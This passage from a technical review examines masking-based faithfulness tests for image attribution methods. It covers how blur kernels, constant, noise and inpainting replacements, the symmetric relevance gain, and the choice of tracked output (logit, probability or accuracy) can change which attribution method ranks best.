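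Their paper focused on the second version, which has no bias terms, so halving every pixel value halves every logit. They proved that for a network with this property, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference input equals the input multiplied by the gradient, so one backward pass replaces about 128. Removing the bias terms lowered accuracy slightly, with the true class among the network's top five guesses for 78.5% of images instead of 79.2%. They used the masking tests to show that the fast attribution was as good as the slow one.

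The mask was a copy of the image blurred with a 51 × 51 Gaussian kernel and $\sigma = 41$. KPM and KNM measure the logit of the target class and, as in the original benchmark, leave out pixels of the opposite sign. KAM and RAM measure accuracy. Better attributions give higher KPM and KAM and lower KNM and RAM.

| Network | Attribution | KPM | KNM | KAM | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With bias | Integrated Gradients | 7.57 | 1.67 | 25.22 | 11.12 |
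| With bias | Random | 3.68 | 3.68 | 14.12 | 14.10 |
| With bias | Gradient | 3.62 | 3.88 | 20.78 | 11.82 |
| With bias | Expected gradients, one reference | 4.92 | 2.97 | 20.49 | 13.76 |
| No bias | Integrated Gradients | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.79 | 11.68 |
| No bias | Random | 3.81 | 3.81 | 13.52 | 13.50 |
| No bias | Gradient | 3.87 | 4.34 | 19.75 | 11.25 |
| No bias | Expected gradients, one reference | 5.41 | 3.19 | 19.47 | 13.19 |
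| No bias | Input × gradient | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.83 | 11.68 |

The random rows are a useful check on the software. Random scores are positive for about half the pixels, so the positive and negative pixels are both random halves of the image, and KPM should equal KNM. Keeping a random tenth of the pixels is the same as hiding a random nine tenths, so KAM should equal RAM. Both pairs agree almost exactly. The last row also agrees almost exactly with the row for Integrated Gradients without bias terms, as the proof requires.

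On ordinary AlexNet, the raw gradient does slightly worse than random scores on both signed tests but comes second on RAM, about three quarters of the way from random to Integrated Gradients. On the network without bias terms, it comes first on RAM (11.25 against 11.68). Someone who ran only RAM on that network would conclude that the raw gradient was the best attribution available.

The cause is the same one that made gradients fail the signed tests on synthetic tables. The gradient ignores the difference between the pixel and its replacement, here $x(u) - b(u)$. Blurring brightens pixels that are darker than their surroundings and darkens brighter ones, so the gradient's sign doesn't reliably indicate the effect and, as before, only its size is informative. Hesse and colleagues sensibly conclude that a good attribution should do well on all the tests, and they don't count the gradient as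 competitive.

Integrated Gradients doesn't match the blur perfectly either. With an all-zero reference input, it credits a pixel for its difference from zero, while the test measures the pixel's difference from the blurred copy. Using a blurred reference input might have raised the method's score, but the attributions wouldn't necessarily have explained the network better.

### Negative evidence in photographs

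Hesse and colleagues report four of the six tests, leaving out RPM and RNM. For an additive model, this would lose no information, because the results of the keep tests determine those of the remove tests. But AlexNet is far from additive, so we can't infer from a good KNM score what happens when the negative evidence is removed from an otherwise intact photograph.

*Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) tried this. In one photograph, the network VGG19 misclassified an ox as a hartebeest, a kind of antelope. The map for "ox" gave the face positive scores and the horns negative ones. In the training photographs, all the hartebeests had horns, but not all the oxen did. In an experiment on ImageNet test images, the average probability of the network's top class rose as more negative evidence was removed, as it should under RNM if the attribution is good.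 However, a probability can also rise because the logits of rival classes fall. Hiding the horns, for example, might lower the "hartebeest" logit without raising the "ox" logit.

Other image studies handle negative scores differently, and their results aren't interchangeable with RNM's. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) argues that the usual pixel ordering can't assess negative scores. It instead uses photographs with several labelled objects and tests whether the pixels that score negatively for one object support the others. This rules out ImageNet, where each photograph has a single label. *A matter of attitude* (2023) deletes negative pixels separately, once with black and once with white. In that paper, a negative score means that a darker pixel would help the class, so replacing the pixel with black should help and replacing it with white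 should hurt. A blur has no such fixed direction, because it can lighten or darken the same pixel depending on its neighbours.

Most tests discard either the sign of the scores or the negative scores. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) ran insertion and deletion on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two rankings, one by absolute score and one by positive score with the negatives set to zero. The proposed method's lead over its competitors was smaller under the absolute ranking. Neither ranking tests whether pixels with negative scores really have a negative effect. SHAP's notebook *Image Data Explanation Benchmarking* has ready-made code for the keep-negative and keep-positive tests on images, but it fills the hidden pixels by inpainting and scores only one photograph.

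### How much a blur removes

Hesse and colleagues chose their settings so that the result looked heavily blurred. A kernel of 51 pixels with a sigma of 41 is an odd combination, though. The kernel stops 25 pixels from its centre, where the weight is still

$$e^{-25^2/(2 \cdot 41^2)} \approx 0.83$$

or 83% of the peak. Nearly all of the bell curve's slope lies outside the square, so the blur is almost a plain average of 51 × 51 pixels. To include the curve out to three sigmas, the kernel would have to be 247 pixels wide, which is more than the 224 pixels of a typical input image. The weights that remain have a standard deviation of only about 14 pixels along each axis.

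One way to see what this blur removes is to apply it to a pattern of smooth light and dark stripes. Blurring leaves the spacing of the stripes unchanged and reduces their contrast. For a full Gaussian and stripes that repeat every $\lambda$ pixels, the share of the contrast that survives is

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

For a kernel that stops $r$ pixels from its centre, the share is a ratio of two sums:

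$$\frac{\sum_{k=-r}^{r} e^{-k^2/(2\sigma^2)}\cos(2\pi k/\lambda)}{\sum_{k=-r}^{r} e^{-k^2/(2\sigma^2)}}$$

These formulas give the following shares for vertical or horizontal stripes:

| Stripes repeat every | 51 × 51 kernel, σ = 41 | Full Gaussian, σ = 41 | Full Gaussian, σ = 20 | Full Gaussian, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 11% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 50 pixels | 2% | 0% | 4% | 45% |
| 100 pixels | 64% | 4% | 45% | 82% |
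| 200 pixels | 90% | 44% | 82% | 95% |

For stripes that repeat every 100 pixels, the cut-off kernel leaves 64% of the contrast, while a full Gaussian with the same sigma would leave 4% and a plain 51-pixel average would leave 62%. The sharp cut-off also lets some finer patterns through. Stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep about 11% of their contrast, and stripes that repeat every 34 pixels keep about 19%, but with light and dark swapped.

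The nominal sigma is therefore a poor basis for comparing studies. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) used $\sigma = 20$ and averaged the scores from blurred and black replacements. Unless its kernel was also cut short, that blur removed more of the 100-pixel stripes than the blur with $\sigma = 41$ did. Fong and Vedaldi's setting of 10 blurs large shapes much less and is still in use. Kakati and Puhan (2026) used it for their secondary test in *MambaLIFT*. SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer* hides parts of an image with a blur kernel 128 pixels wide.

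The amount of blur needed depends on the network. *Attribution in Scale and Space*, which uses blurring to compute attributions, says the maximum blur should be strong enough to remove all information from the image. Inspecting the blurred image by eye is a weak check of this, because a network may use faint colour differences that people overlook. An easy check is to measure the network's accuracy on the fully blurred images. In a keep test by absolute score, this accuracy is the first point on the curve, so the tester already has it.

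### Flat regions, leftover colour and new edges

Inside a flat region, every pixel equals the average of its neighbours, so blurring leaves it unchanged. With the 51 × 51 kernel, masking has no effect on pixels in a clear blue sky that are more than 25 pixels from its edge. The same is true of a sky that darkens steadily towards the top, because the lighter and darker neighbours cancel. If a network recognises aeroplanes partly by the blue around them, an attribution that gives the sky a high score is faithful, but the test will penalise it. In a remove test, the first steps mask the highly ranked sky pixels without lowering the output.

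A blurred mask tests whether the network needs the detail that the blur destroys. A blurred lemon is still yellow and roughly oval. If those cues are enough for the network, even the fully masked image scores well, and the curves do little to separate good rankings from bad ones. A wider blur removes more of the cues, but it also pushes the replacement towards one average colour for the whole photograph, which brings back the patches that the blur was meant to avoid.

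The surviving colour and shape come partly from the hidden pixels themselves. Covert and colleagues count a feature as removed only if changing its value doesn't change the model's output. A blurred copy doesn't meet this definition, because the tester computes it from the whole original image. This effect is negligible for an isolated pixel, which contributes only about 0.04% of its own replacement under the 51 × 51 kernel. But if the test hides an object 100 pixels across, the replacements near its centre are averages of only the object's own pixels.

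Blurring also creates edges, although it is known for avoiding them. Where a visible pixel meets a hidden neighbour of the same original colour, the masked image has a step of height $|x(u) - b(u)|$. This is also how much masking changes the hidden pixel, so a tester can't remove detail there without creating an edge. In a flat region, masking has no effect and creates no step. On a zebra's coat, hiding half of a white stripe turns that half grey and leaves a hard line down the middle of the stripe.

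The number of boundaries between sharp and blurred regions depends on the attribution. A smooth Grad-CAM blob has one outline. The fine speckle of Integrated Gradients can scatter sharp pixels among blurred ones over much of the image, so the network receives as input a texture found in neither the original nor the blurred copy. Fong and Vedaldi limited this problem by forcing their masks to be smooth, but a masking test has to follow whatever ranking it is given. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) also warns that the shape of the hidden region may carry information about the class. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that blurring preserves the coarse statistics of an image but still changes the data distribution. It therefore reports deletion scores with both blurred and zero replacements, on the grounds that agreement between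 them is more informative than either score alone.

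## Other replacement values and how they change the ranking

A heavy blur leaves colour and rough shape in the hidden regions. Testers can remove these too by choosing from about a dozen other replacements, ranging from plain black to pixels produced by an image generator. Each replacement also adds something new to the image, which may affect the network's output as much as the loss of the original content does. Two attributions can therefore swap ranks when the tester changes the replacement, even on a linear model with two features.

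### What each replacement removes and adds

Replacing a region with black removes all its colour and detail and adds a dark patch with hard edges. It barely changes pixels that were already dark, so a black cat hidden this way keeps its silhouette. Researchers often write "zero" instead of "black", but the two can differ. For many image networks, software subtracts the dataset's mean colour from the pixel values first, and setting a region to zero after that step fills it with the mean colour instead of black. The mean colour usually makes softer edges than black. Other constants include the dataset's median colour, a random colour, and the average colour of the photograph itself, which preserves the overall tint.

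A network may treat a plain patch as evidence, although people tend to see it as missing information. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, altered randomly chosen pixels by deleting them, blurring them or giving them the mean colour. In their examples, two kinds of network changed their predictions even though most of the content was still visible. Elsewhere in the paper, altered photographs are classified as "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain".

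Random noise destroys colour and shape and adds a fine grain that photographs rarely have. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, about two thirds of the values drawn from a standard normal distribution fall outside that range.

Shuffling pixels keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. Shuffling within a small neighbourhood turns a lemon into yellow speckle, while shuffling across the whole image also scatters the yellow. A more elaborate version treats the image as a sum of striped patterns, each with a strength and a position. Scrambling the positions breaks up the shapes but keeps the mix of coarse and fine detail. Scrambling the strengths changes that mix but can leave some trace of the original layout.

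A tester can also replace the masked region with the same region of a random training photograph. The patch then looks natural, but it may show part of a different object. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) found that such patches made the network's confidence in the original class fall steeply. They think the contradiction between old and new content stops the network from using what is left of the original image.

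Inpainting fills the gap with content that fits the surroundings. It adds the least visible damage, but it may restore what the tester meant to hide. With vision transformers, the tester can leave patches out instead of replacing them, because these networks cut the image into patches and can process an incomplete set. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, used attention masking for its main tests as the most principled option. Attention masking stops the network from drawing on the hidden patches. Ordinary convolutional networks need a complete grid of pixels, so they still require replacement values.

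### A linear model with two features

As shown earlier, the best ranking for a linear model orders the features by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, where $r_i$ is the replacement. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) use this fact in *Back to the Baseline* to show that common replacements favour different attribution methods. If the replacement is zero, the best ranking is by $w_i x_i$, the gradient multiplied by the input. Occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients give the same ranking for a linear model if they also use zeros. If the tester instead adds noise to the original value, $x_i$ cancels out of the change and the ranking depends only on the weight $w_i$. Picard and colleagues conclude that added noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

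Take $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the point (1, 5), where the output is 8. The gradient is (3, 1), so it ranks $x_1$ first. Gradient times input is (3, 5), so it ranks $x_2$ first. Noise spread evenly between 0 and 1 averages ½, so adding it to $x_1$ changes the output by 1.5 on average, and adding it to $x_2$ changes the output by 0.5. In a deletion test, where a low area is good, the two rankings give these average results:

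| Treatment of the removed feature | Ranking | Outputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with zero | Gradient | 8, 5, 0 | 4.50 |
| Replace with zero | Gradient × input | 8, 3, 0 | 3.50 |
| Add noise | Gradient | 8, 9.5, 10 | 9.25 |
| Add noise | Gradient × input | 8, 8.5, 10 | 8.75 |
| Subtract noise | Gradient | 8, 6.5, 6 | 6.75 |
| Subtract noise | Gradient × input | 8, 7.5, 6 | 7.25 |

Replacing inputs with zeros favours gradient times input, which agrees with the paper's first result. But the rows for added noise contradict its second result, because the proof in the appendix has a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so starting with the largest weight makes the curve rise fastest and gives the highest area instead of the lowest. The gradient ranks first only if the tester subtracts the noise or measures the absolute change. Noise with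 a mean of zero would leave the average output at 8 in any order, so it couldn't distinguish between any two rankings.

The slip doesn't affect the main point. The best ranking depends on the inputs when features are replaced with zeros but not when noise is added, so no single ranking can be best for both. But the result is narrower than it seems, because the paper's list of replacements describes the noise as filling the region, not as being added to the original pixels. Filling a feature with noise between 0 and 1 has the same average effect on a linear model as filling it with ½. The contributions are then 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 × 4.5 = 4.5, so gradient times input again gives the best ranking.

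### Eleven replacements on two networks

A deep network has no such formula, so Picard and colleagues measured the effect directly. They computed more than 20,000 explanations, using the Xplique toolkit with its default settings. About 14,000 were for a ResNet50 and 6,000 for a vision transformer, both classifying ImageNet photographs. On the ResNet50 they compared over 15 attribution methods under eleven replacements:

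- five constants: zero, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour, a random colour, and the average colour of the photograph;
- uniform noise and normal noise;
- shuffling across the whole image and shuffling within a neighbourhood;
- scrambling the strengths or the positions of the striped patterns.

They used nine replacements on the transformer.

The deletion ranking changed considerably with the replacement value on both networks. A researcher with a new attribution method could therefore try different values and would have some chance of finding one under which the method ranks first. The insertion ranking was much steadier on the ResNet50 and somewhat less steady on the transformer.

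Picard and colleagues don't consider insertion the more trustworthy test, though. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out of distribution for the network, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly familiar. They measured unfamiliarity in the network's own terms. The second-to-last layer turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, and the score is the distance to the nearest training image $x_j$ in that space:

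$$\text{unfamiliarity}(x) = \min_j \,\|h(x) - h(x_j)\|$$

Two photographs that differ in most of their pixels can be close by this measure if the network detects the same things in both.

The shapes of the curves explain much of the difference between the tests. A deletion curve is high at the beginning, when the photograph is almost intact, so most of its area builds up there. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values. If the attribution is good, the output rises while most pixels are still missing, so much of the area comes from heavily altered images. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion favours whichever attribution returns the network to familiar images in the fewest steps, and that this explains why the replacement matters less. The 80% figure depends on where one draws the line between familiar and unfamiliar images, since the distance has no natural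 cut-off. The ranking would also be steady if some attributions really were better than others, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

The researchers also measured how much information each replacement removes, by how far the average logit falls as more of the image is replaced. None of the existing replacements both removed much information and kept the images close to the training data. The ones that lowered the logits most pushed the images furthest from that data. In several cases, the ResNet50 assigned a high probability to some class even when the image consisted entirely of replacement values, so some replacements were not neutral on their own.

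### The case for inpainting, and the husky problem

Inpainting looks like a way out of this trade-off, because the filled image can resemble a normal photograph. There is also a theoretical argument for it. Suppose a generator fills the hidden region with content $z$, drawn from everything that could plausibly accompany the visible part $x_S$. Averaging the classifier's output over many such fills gives

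$$p(c \mid x_S) = \sum_z p(c \mid x_S, z)\,p(z \mid x_S)$$

This is the probability of class $c$ given only the visible pixels. The imputation tests for tabular data work on the same principle. The equation assumes that the generator matches the true distribution of images and that the classifier's probabilities are correct. Real systems meet both conditions only approximately.

Blücher and colleagues hid patches of photographs in random order and recorded the probability a network gave to the original class. The area under this curve is their reference-out-of-model-scope score, or R-OMS. Despite its name, a high score means that the altered images stay within the model's scope, because the network can still use what remains of the photograph. They compared filling the patches with the mean colour, training-set patches, a colour from the same image, pixels extended from the surroundings by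 a simple algorithm, and inpainting from a diffusion model. The diffusion model scored highest on two versions of ResNet50. On a vision transformer, its results closely matched those from leaving the patches out, even in the network's internal activations. They count this match in favour of diffusion inpainting because leaving patches out adds no artificial content.

The same replacement can also affect the two versions of ResNet50 differently, even though they share an architecture. One was trained with a newer procedure that exposes the network to many altered images. It could still identify photographs with much of their area covered in the mean colour, while the standard version could not. Blücher and colleagues therefore warn against judging masked images by eye.

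Picard and colleagues object that inpainting can put back the evidence it is supposed to remove. In one of their examples, a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful attribution ranks the snow first, so a deletion test starts by hiding it. The inpainting model then fills the gap around the husky with snow, so the husky score hardly falls and the faithful attribution does badly. An attribution that wrongly ranks the dog first does no better, because the model replaces the dog with more snow and the score may even rise. The test therefore doesn't show which attribution is right. In another of their examples, one mask hid scattered pixels and the other hid a more structured region, but the model restored much the same scene both times, so the two attributions would get about the same deletion score.

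The snow is predictable from the rest of the photograph, so removing it loses little information, which is a point in favor of inpainting. But most testers want to know which pixels the network uses, and this network uses the snow. The same conflict arises when testers impute removed values in tables.

If a generator restores the object that the tester hid, the original class stays probable and R-OMS goes up. Picard and colleagues would count the same result against the replacement, because it left the evidence in place. On its own, a high R-OMS can mean either that the network made good use of the visible patches or that the generator recreated the hidden ones.

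Cohen and colleagues use inpainting to change the predicted class rather than to restore the scene. They give Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, the name of the class that the network ranked second, and have it repaint the highest-ranked 10% to 50% of the image in patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The attribution gets credit only if the network's prediction changes to that second class, and not to another class such as "jigsaw puzzle". A weight between 0 and 1 then reduces the credit if the new evidence lies outside the repainted area and wasn't already evidence for the second class. They stop at 50% because beyond that the generator often succeeds by adding another object.

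On three convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first under deletion, blurring and the mean colour, while Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, ranked first under the new test. The conventional tests also often failed to separate real attributions from random ones. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad scores well on them because masking its scattered pixels produces stranger images. The new test may have the opposite bias, because Stable Diffusion handles isolated pixels poorly. Working in patches reduces this problem, but a compact region is still easier to repaint as a new object than a scattered one. The weight also comes from running the attribution method again on the repainted image, so the score partly depends on the method under test. In a user study, the new ranking agreed better with people's preferences than the older ones, but this is evidence of plausibility,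 not faithfulness.

The tester also has to choose an inpainting model. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) compared four for explaining a seal detector. LaMa and FLUX.1-dev often left unrealistic or incomplete fills, and SDXL was inconsistent, so the researchers chose Stable Diffusion after looking at the results. A better check is to repeat the whole experiment with another inpainting model. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removed objects from photographs to see how people's and models' descriptions changed, and its main finding held with a second inpainting model of a very different design.

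### A replacement computed for one network

Picard and colleagues concluded from the husky example that the replacement should depend on the network rather than the photograph, because what counts as an empty image differs between networks. They therefore searched for an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer, whose output feeds the last layer.

The search keeps the strengths of the striped patterns fixed at their average over the dataset, so that the result has a natural mix of coarse and fine detail. It changes only their positions, or phases, $\varphi$:

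$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\,\big\|h\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|^2$$

Here $r$ contains the fixed strengths, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ sums the patterns into an image, and $h$ again gives the values in the second-to-last layer. If the search succeeds completely, $h$ is zero and the logits equal the last layer's bias terms. The tester runs the search once per network and then copies pixels from the resulting image, just as they would from a blurred copy. The images for nine networks looked very different from one another, so a replacement that is empty for one network may not be empty for another.

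This replacement gave a better trade-off than the others, removing more information while staying closer to the training data. But part of this success follows from the design. An image with $h = 0$ gives no evidence to the last layer, so it must do well on information removal. Its distance to the nearest training image is also the length of the shortest $h(x_j)$ in the training set, which limits how unfamiliar it can be. These guarantees cover only the fully replaced image, while a test mostly uses mixtures of photograph and replacement, which can still have hard edges between the two. The search may also stop at an imperfect solution, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. Above all, a better trade-off doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of attributions is closer to the truth. Checking that would take a model whose important features are known.

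### Combining both removal orders

Blücher and colleagues tried to make the choice of replacement matter less by changing the score. They ran each test in two directions, removing either the most influential features first or the least influential first. With a good attribution, the curve falls quickly in the first direction and slowly in the second. (A formula in the paper labels these the wrong way round, but the accompanying diagram is correct.) The two directions can disagree badly, as their opening example shows. Each cell lists three attributions from best to worst, where "gradient" means its absolute size:

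| Removed first | Training-set patches | Diffusion inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Least influential | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient |

Integrated Gradients comes first in two of the four tests and last in the other two.

Their explanation starts from the area under the random curve, which is the R-OMS score, $R$. If the output is a probability, removing the most influential features first can lower the area from $R$ to 0 at best, and removing the least influential first can raise it from $R$ to 1. With a harsh replacement, even a random ranking ruins the image quickly, so $R$ is small and removing the most influential features first leaves little room to show that one attribution is better than another. A gentle replacement makes $R$ large and leaves little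 room when the least influential features are removed first. In the experiments, as this explanation predicts, the gap between attribution methods grew with $R$ when the most influential features were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank with $R$ when the least influential were removed first (−0.92).

The symmetric relevance gain, or SRG, adds the improvement over random in both directions:

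$$\text{SRG} = (R - A_{\text{most}}) + (A_{\text{least}} - R) = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}}$$

$A_{\text{most}}$ and $A_{\text{least}}$ are the areas from removing the most and the least influential features first. $R$ cancels out, and a random ranking scores zero on average. Removing the least influential features first is the insertion test in reverse, so SRG equals the insertion score minus the deletion score when both use the same replacement. SRG is also the sum of the two line-corrected scores of Hama and colleagues. In the earlier four-feature example, that sum is 3 + 3 = 6.

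To test SRG, Blücher and colleagues combined five replacements, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet50 into 40 setups, using 100 ImageNet photographs. The setups produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods when the most influential features went first, and 23 when the least influential went first. With SRG, there were only 7 rankings, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. SRG also made LRP's score steadier across the setups, with a variance of 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate gains.

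The replacement had more influence on R-OMS than any other choice. Its typical effect was 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the patches' shape. The number of patches also changed which replacements worked well. Constant colours did better with a few large patches, while inpainting did better with many small ones, since small gaps are easier to fill.

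SRG can't completely remove the dependence on the replacement value, as the two-feature model shows. With zeros as the replacement, gradient times input has an SRG of 4.5 − 3.5 = 1 and the gradient has −1. With subtracted noise, the order reverses, and gradient times input has −0.5 while the gradient has 0.5. Combining the two directions removes the effect of a replacement that damages every ranking equally, but different replacements still make different features important.

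Picard and colleagues found the same on a real network. They calculated SRG for twelve attribution methods and ten replacements on a ResNet50 and report that the rankings were as unstable as before. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues had not included replacements that remove a lot of information. This may be only part of the reason the results differ, because the training-set patches in the earlier study already made the network's confidence collapse. The number of methods probably matters too, since Blücher and colleagues ranked seven entries, including the random one, which allows 5,040 orders. Twelve methods allow about 479 million, so small changes in score can change the ranking in many more ways. SRG may well reduce the instability without making the choice of replacement irrelevant.

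Some attribution methods also hide features, and their scores can depend on whether they fill the gaps the same way the test does. In the final benchmark of Blücher and colleagues, the test filled gaps from the surrounding pixels. Shapley values scored 0.47 when they used the same filling method and 0.40 when they used the mean colour. Both scores beat the 0.35 of LRP, the best of the pixel-by-pixel methods.

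### Current practice

Several papers from 2026 use more than one replacement value. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) averages its scores over black, the mean colour and a blurred copy, and also reports each separately. It uses all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. LeGrad and Transition Attention are attribution methods for transformers, and AHA is the paper's own method. Here are some of the deletion scores for a vision transformer, where lower is better.

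| Method | Black | Mean colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.2542 | 0.2802 | 0.3230 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.1555 | 0.1751 | 0.2266 |
| Transition Attention | 0.1402 | 0.1551 | 0.2011 |
| LeGrad | 0.1390 | 0.1554 | 0.2053 |
| AHA | 0.1195 | 0.1327 | 0.1621 |

Every score is worse with blur than with black, so a deletion score means little unless the replacement is named. The ranking hardly changes, though. The ten entries in the full comparison have the same order under the mean colour and the blur, and under black only LeGrad and Transition Attention swap places, with a tiny gap between them. Møller and colleagues also found a stable ranking across three replacements. Black, the mean colour and a blur all produce smooth patches, whereas noise and scrambling alter an image differently, so agreement among the first three is little evidence that the ranking would hold under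 the other two. This difference may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Picard and colleagues.

Other papers choose one replacement for the main result and repeat the test with another. Kakati and Puhan compared MambaLIFT, their attribution method for the VMamba image networks, with the older MambaLRP on 1,000 photographs, using SRG measured in logits as the score. With the mean colour, MambaLIFT led by 0.28 on the smaller network (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35) and by 0.09 on the larger one (0.03 to 0.16). With a blurred copy, the intervals fell to 0.003 to 0.118 on the smaller network and −0.029 to 0.087 on the larger. By the standards they had set in advance, these blurred-copy results made MambaLIFT no worse than MambaLRP on the smaller network and equivalent to it on the larger. They had also tuned both methods on separate photographs using the mean colour,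 so the mean colour wasn't a neutral choice for the main test.

The same experiment shows that using the test's replacement value as an attribution's reference input doesn't always help. With the mean colour as the replacement, Integrated Gradients scored 0.42 on the smaller network when the mean colour was also its reference input, and 2.54 when it averaged over four noise images instead.

The replacement had a much larger effect in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026). The study compared four networks, each with its own attribution method, on finding defects in silicon wafer maps. With zeros as the replacement, a small vision transformer had the best deletion score, at 0.221, and the others ranged from 0.440 to 0.544. With a light blur ($\sigma = 3$), the transformer's score rose to 0.693 and it dropped to third, while the bottom two networks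 moved into the top two places. The researchers point out that a blur can leave much of a compact defect visible. Zero is the better choice here because it is the normal background value on these maps.

In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, an attribution method for transformers, had the best deletion scores under every replacement. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that the order of the two changed with the replacement. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) used the mean colour for its main deletion test. Its second test filled each gap from the neighbouring pixels and added a little noise.

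A ranking can change by chance, even when the replacements measure the same thing. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested explanations for a detector of AI-generated images, and its ranking changed when the researchers used the mean colour instead of the blur as the replacement. But neither replacement separated any of the methods from a random map, and the test with the mean colour covered only 120 of the 368 images, so chance alone could have reordered the methods.

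## Which output is tracked, in what steps, and how the curve is summarised

After fixing what replaces the hidden features, the tester still has to decide which output to record, how many features to hide at a time, and how to turn the curve into a score. Any of these choices can change which attribution scores best.

### Logit, probability, accuracy or a flipped prediction

Suppose a network with two classes gives a photograph a "cat" logit of 3 and a "dog" logit of 2. The tester hides one patch at a time:

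| Hidden | Cat logit | Dog logit | Cat probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| Patch A | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Patch B | 1 | 0 | 73% |

Suppose an image classifier chooses between "cat" and "dog", and patch A is evidence for "dog" only. Hiding patch A lowers the dog logit, which raises the cat probability but leaves the cat logit unchanged. Patch B, perhaps some fur, supports both classes equally. Hiding it lowers both logits by the same amount, so the cat logit falls but the cat probability stays the same. Which patch appears to matter for "cat" therefore depends on whether the tester tracks the logit or the probability.

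*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) recommends subtracting the average weight across classes before computing attributions, so that a feature like patch B scores zero. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) points out that without such a step, adding the same amount to every logit can change a heat map without changing any prediction.

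The gradient of the probability makes this correction automatically. If $y_s$ is the logit of class $s$ and $t$ is the target class, then

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla y_t - \sum_{s \neq t}\alpha_s \nabla y_s\Big), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

The bracket compares the target class with the other classes, giving the most weight to the most likely ones. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, call this a weighted contrast. For one photograph, a network gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 73% and "black-footed albatross" 22%. They blurred the pixels that Grad-CAM scored negatively for the albatross. This should have raised the albatross's probability, but the probability fell to 1% because the bird's body supported both classes, the fulmar more strongly. When they blurred the pixels that the weighted version of Grad-CAM scored negatively instead, the albatross's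 probability rose to 84%.

They repeated this on five datasets of similar-looking classes, such as bird species or car models. On the bird dataset, the second most likely class initially had an average of 29% of the top two classes' combined probability. Keeping only its positive pixels raised this to 41% with ordinary Grad-CAM and 78% with the weighted version. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, got 46% and 76% with their own code, after making sure that both versions blurred the same number of pixels.

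Ordinary Grad-CAM explains the logit, but the test tracked a probability, so these results don't show that the method is unfaithful. In a separate experiment, Eriksson and colleagues confirmed that changing the pixels slightly along the logit's gradient raised the logit, while changing them along the weighted gradient raised the probability and accuracy. An attribution should therefore explain the same output that the test records.

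Sources disagree about whether the mismatch matters more or less when there are many classes. Wang and Wang argue that a single logit omits more information as classes are added, while *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the two kinds of attribution converged. The formula suggests that the mismatch depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes, not on how many there are. If one rival holds most of that probability, its gradient dominates the sum whether there are ten classes or a thousand.

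Probabilities also have a ceiling. If the target logit leads its only rival by 10, hiding features that halve the lead lowers the probability only from 99.995% to 99.3%. One alternative is the log-odds, which *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) uses to compare predictions before and after masking:

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = y_t - \log\sum_{s\neq t} e^{y_s}$$

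It takes the rivals into account but has no ceiling, and in this example it falls from 10 to 5.

Accuracy is a cruder measure because it changes only when a prediction becomes right or wrong. In a two-class model, a drop in the correct class's probability from 99% to 51% leaves accuracy unchanged, while a drop from 51% to 49% counts as a full error. For a single input, the tester can record the fraction of features hidden when the predicted class flips. If every prediction starts out correct, flips once and stays wrong, the area under the accuracy curve equals the average of this fraction. Real predictions sometimes flip back, so a report should say whether the test stops at the first flip.

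### Predicted class or true class

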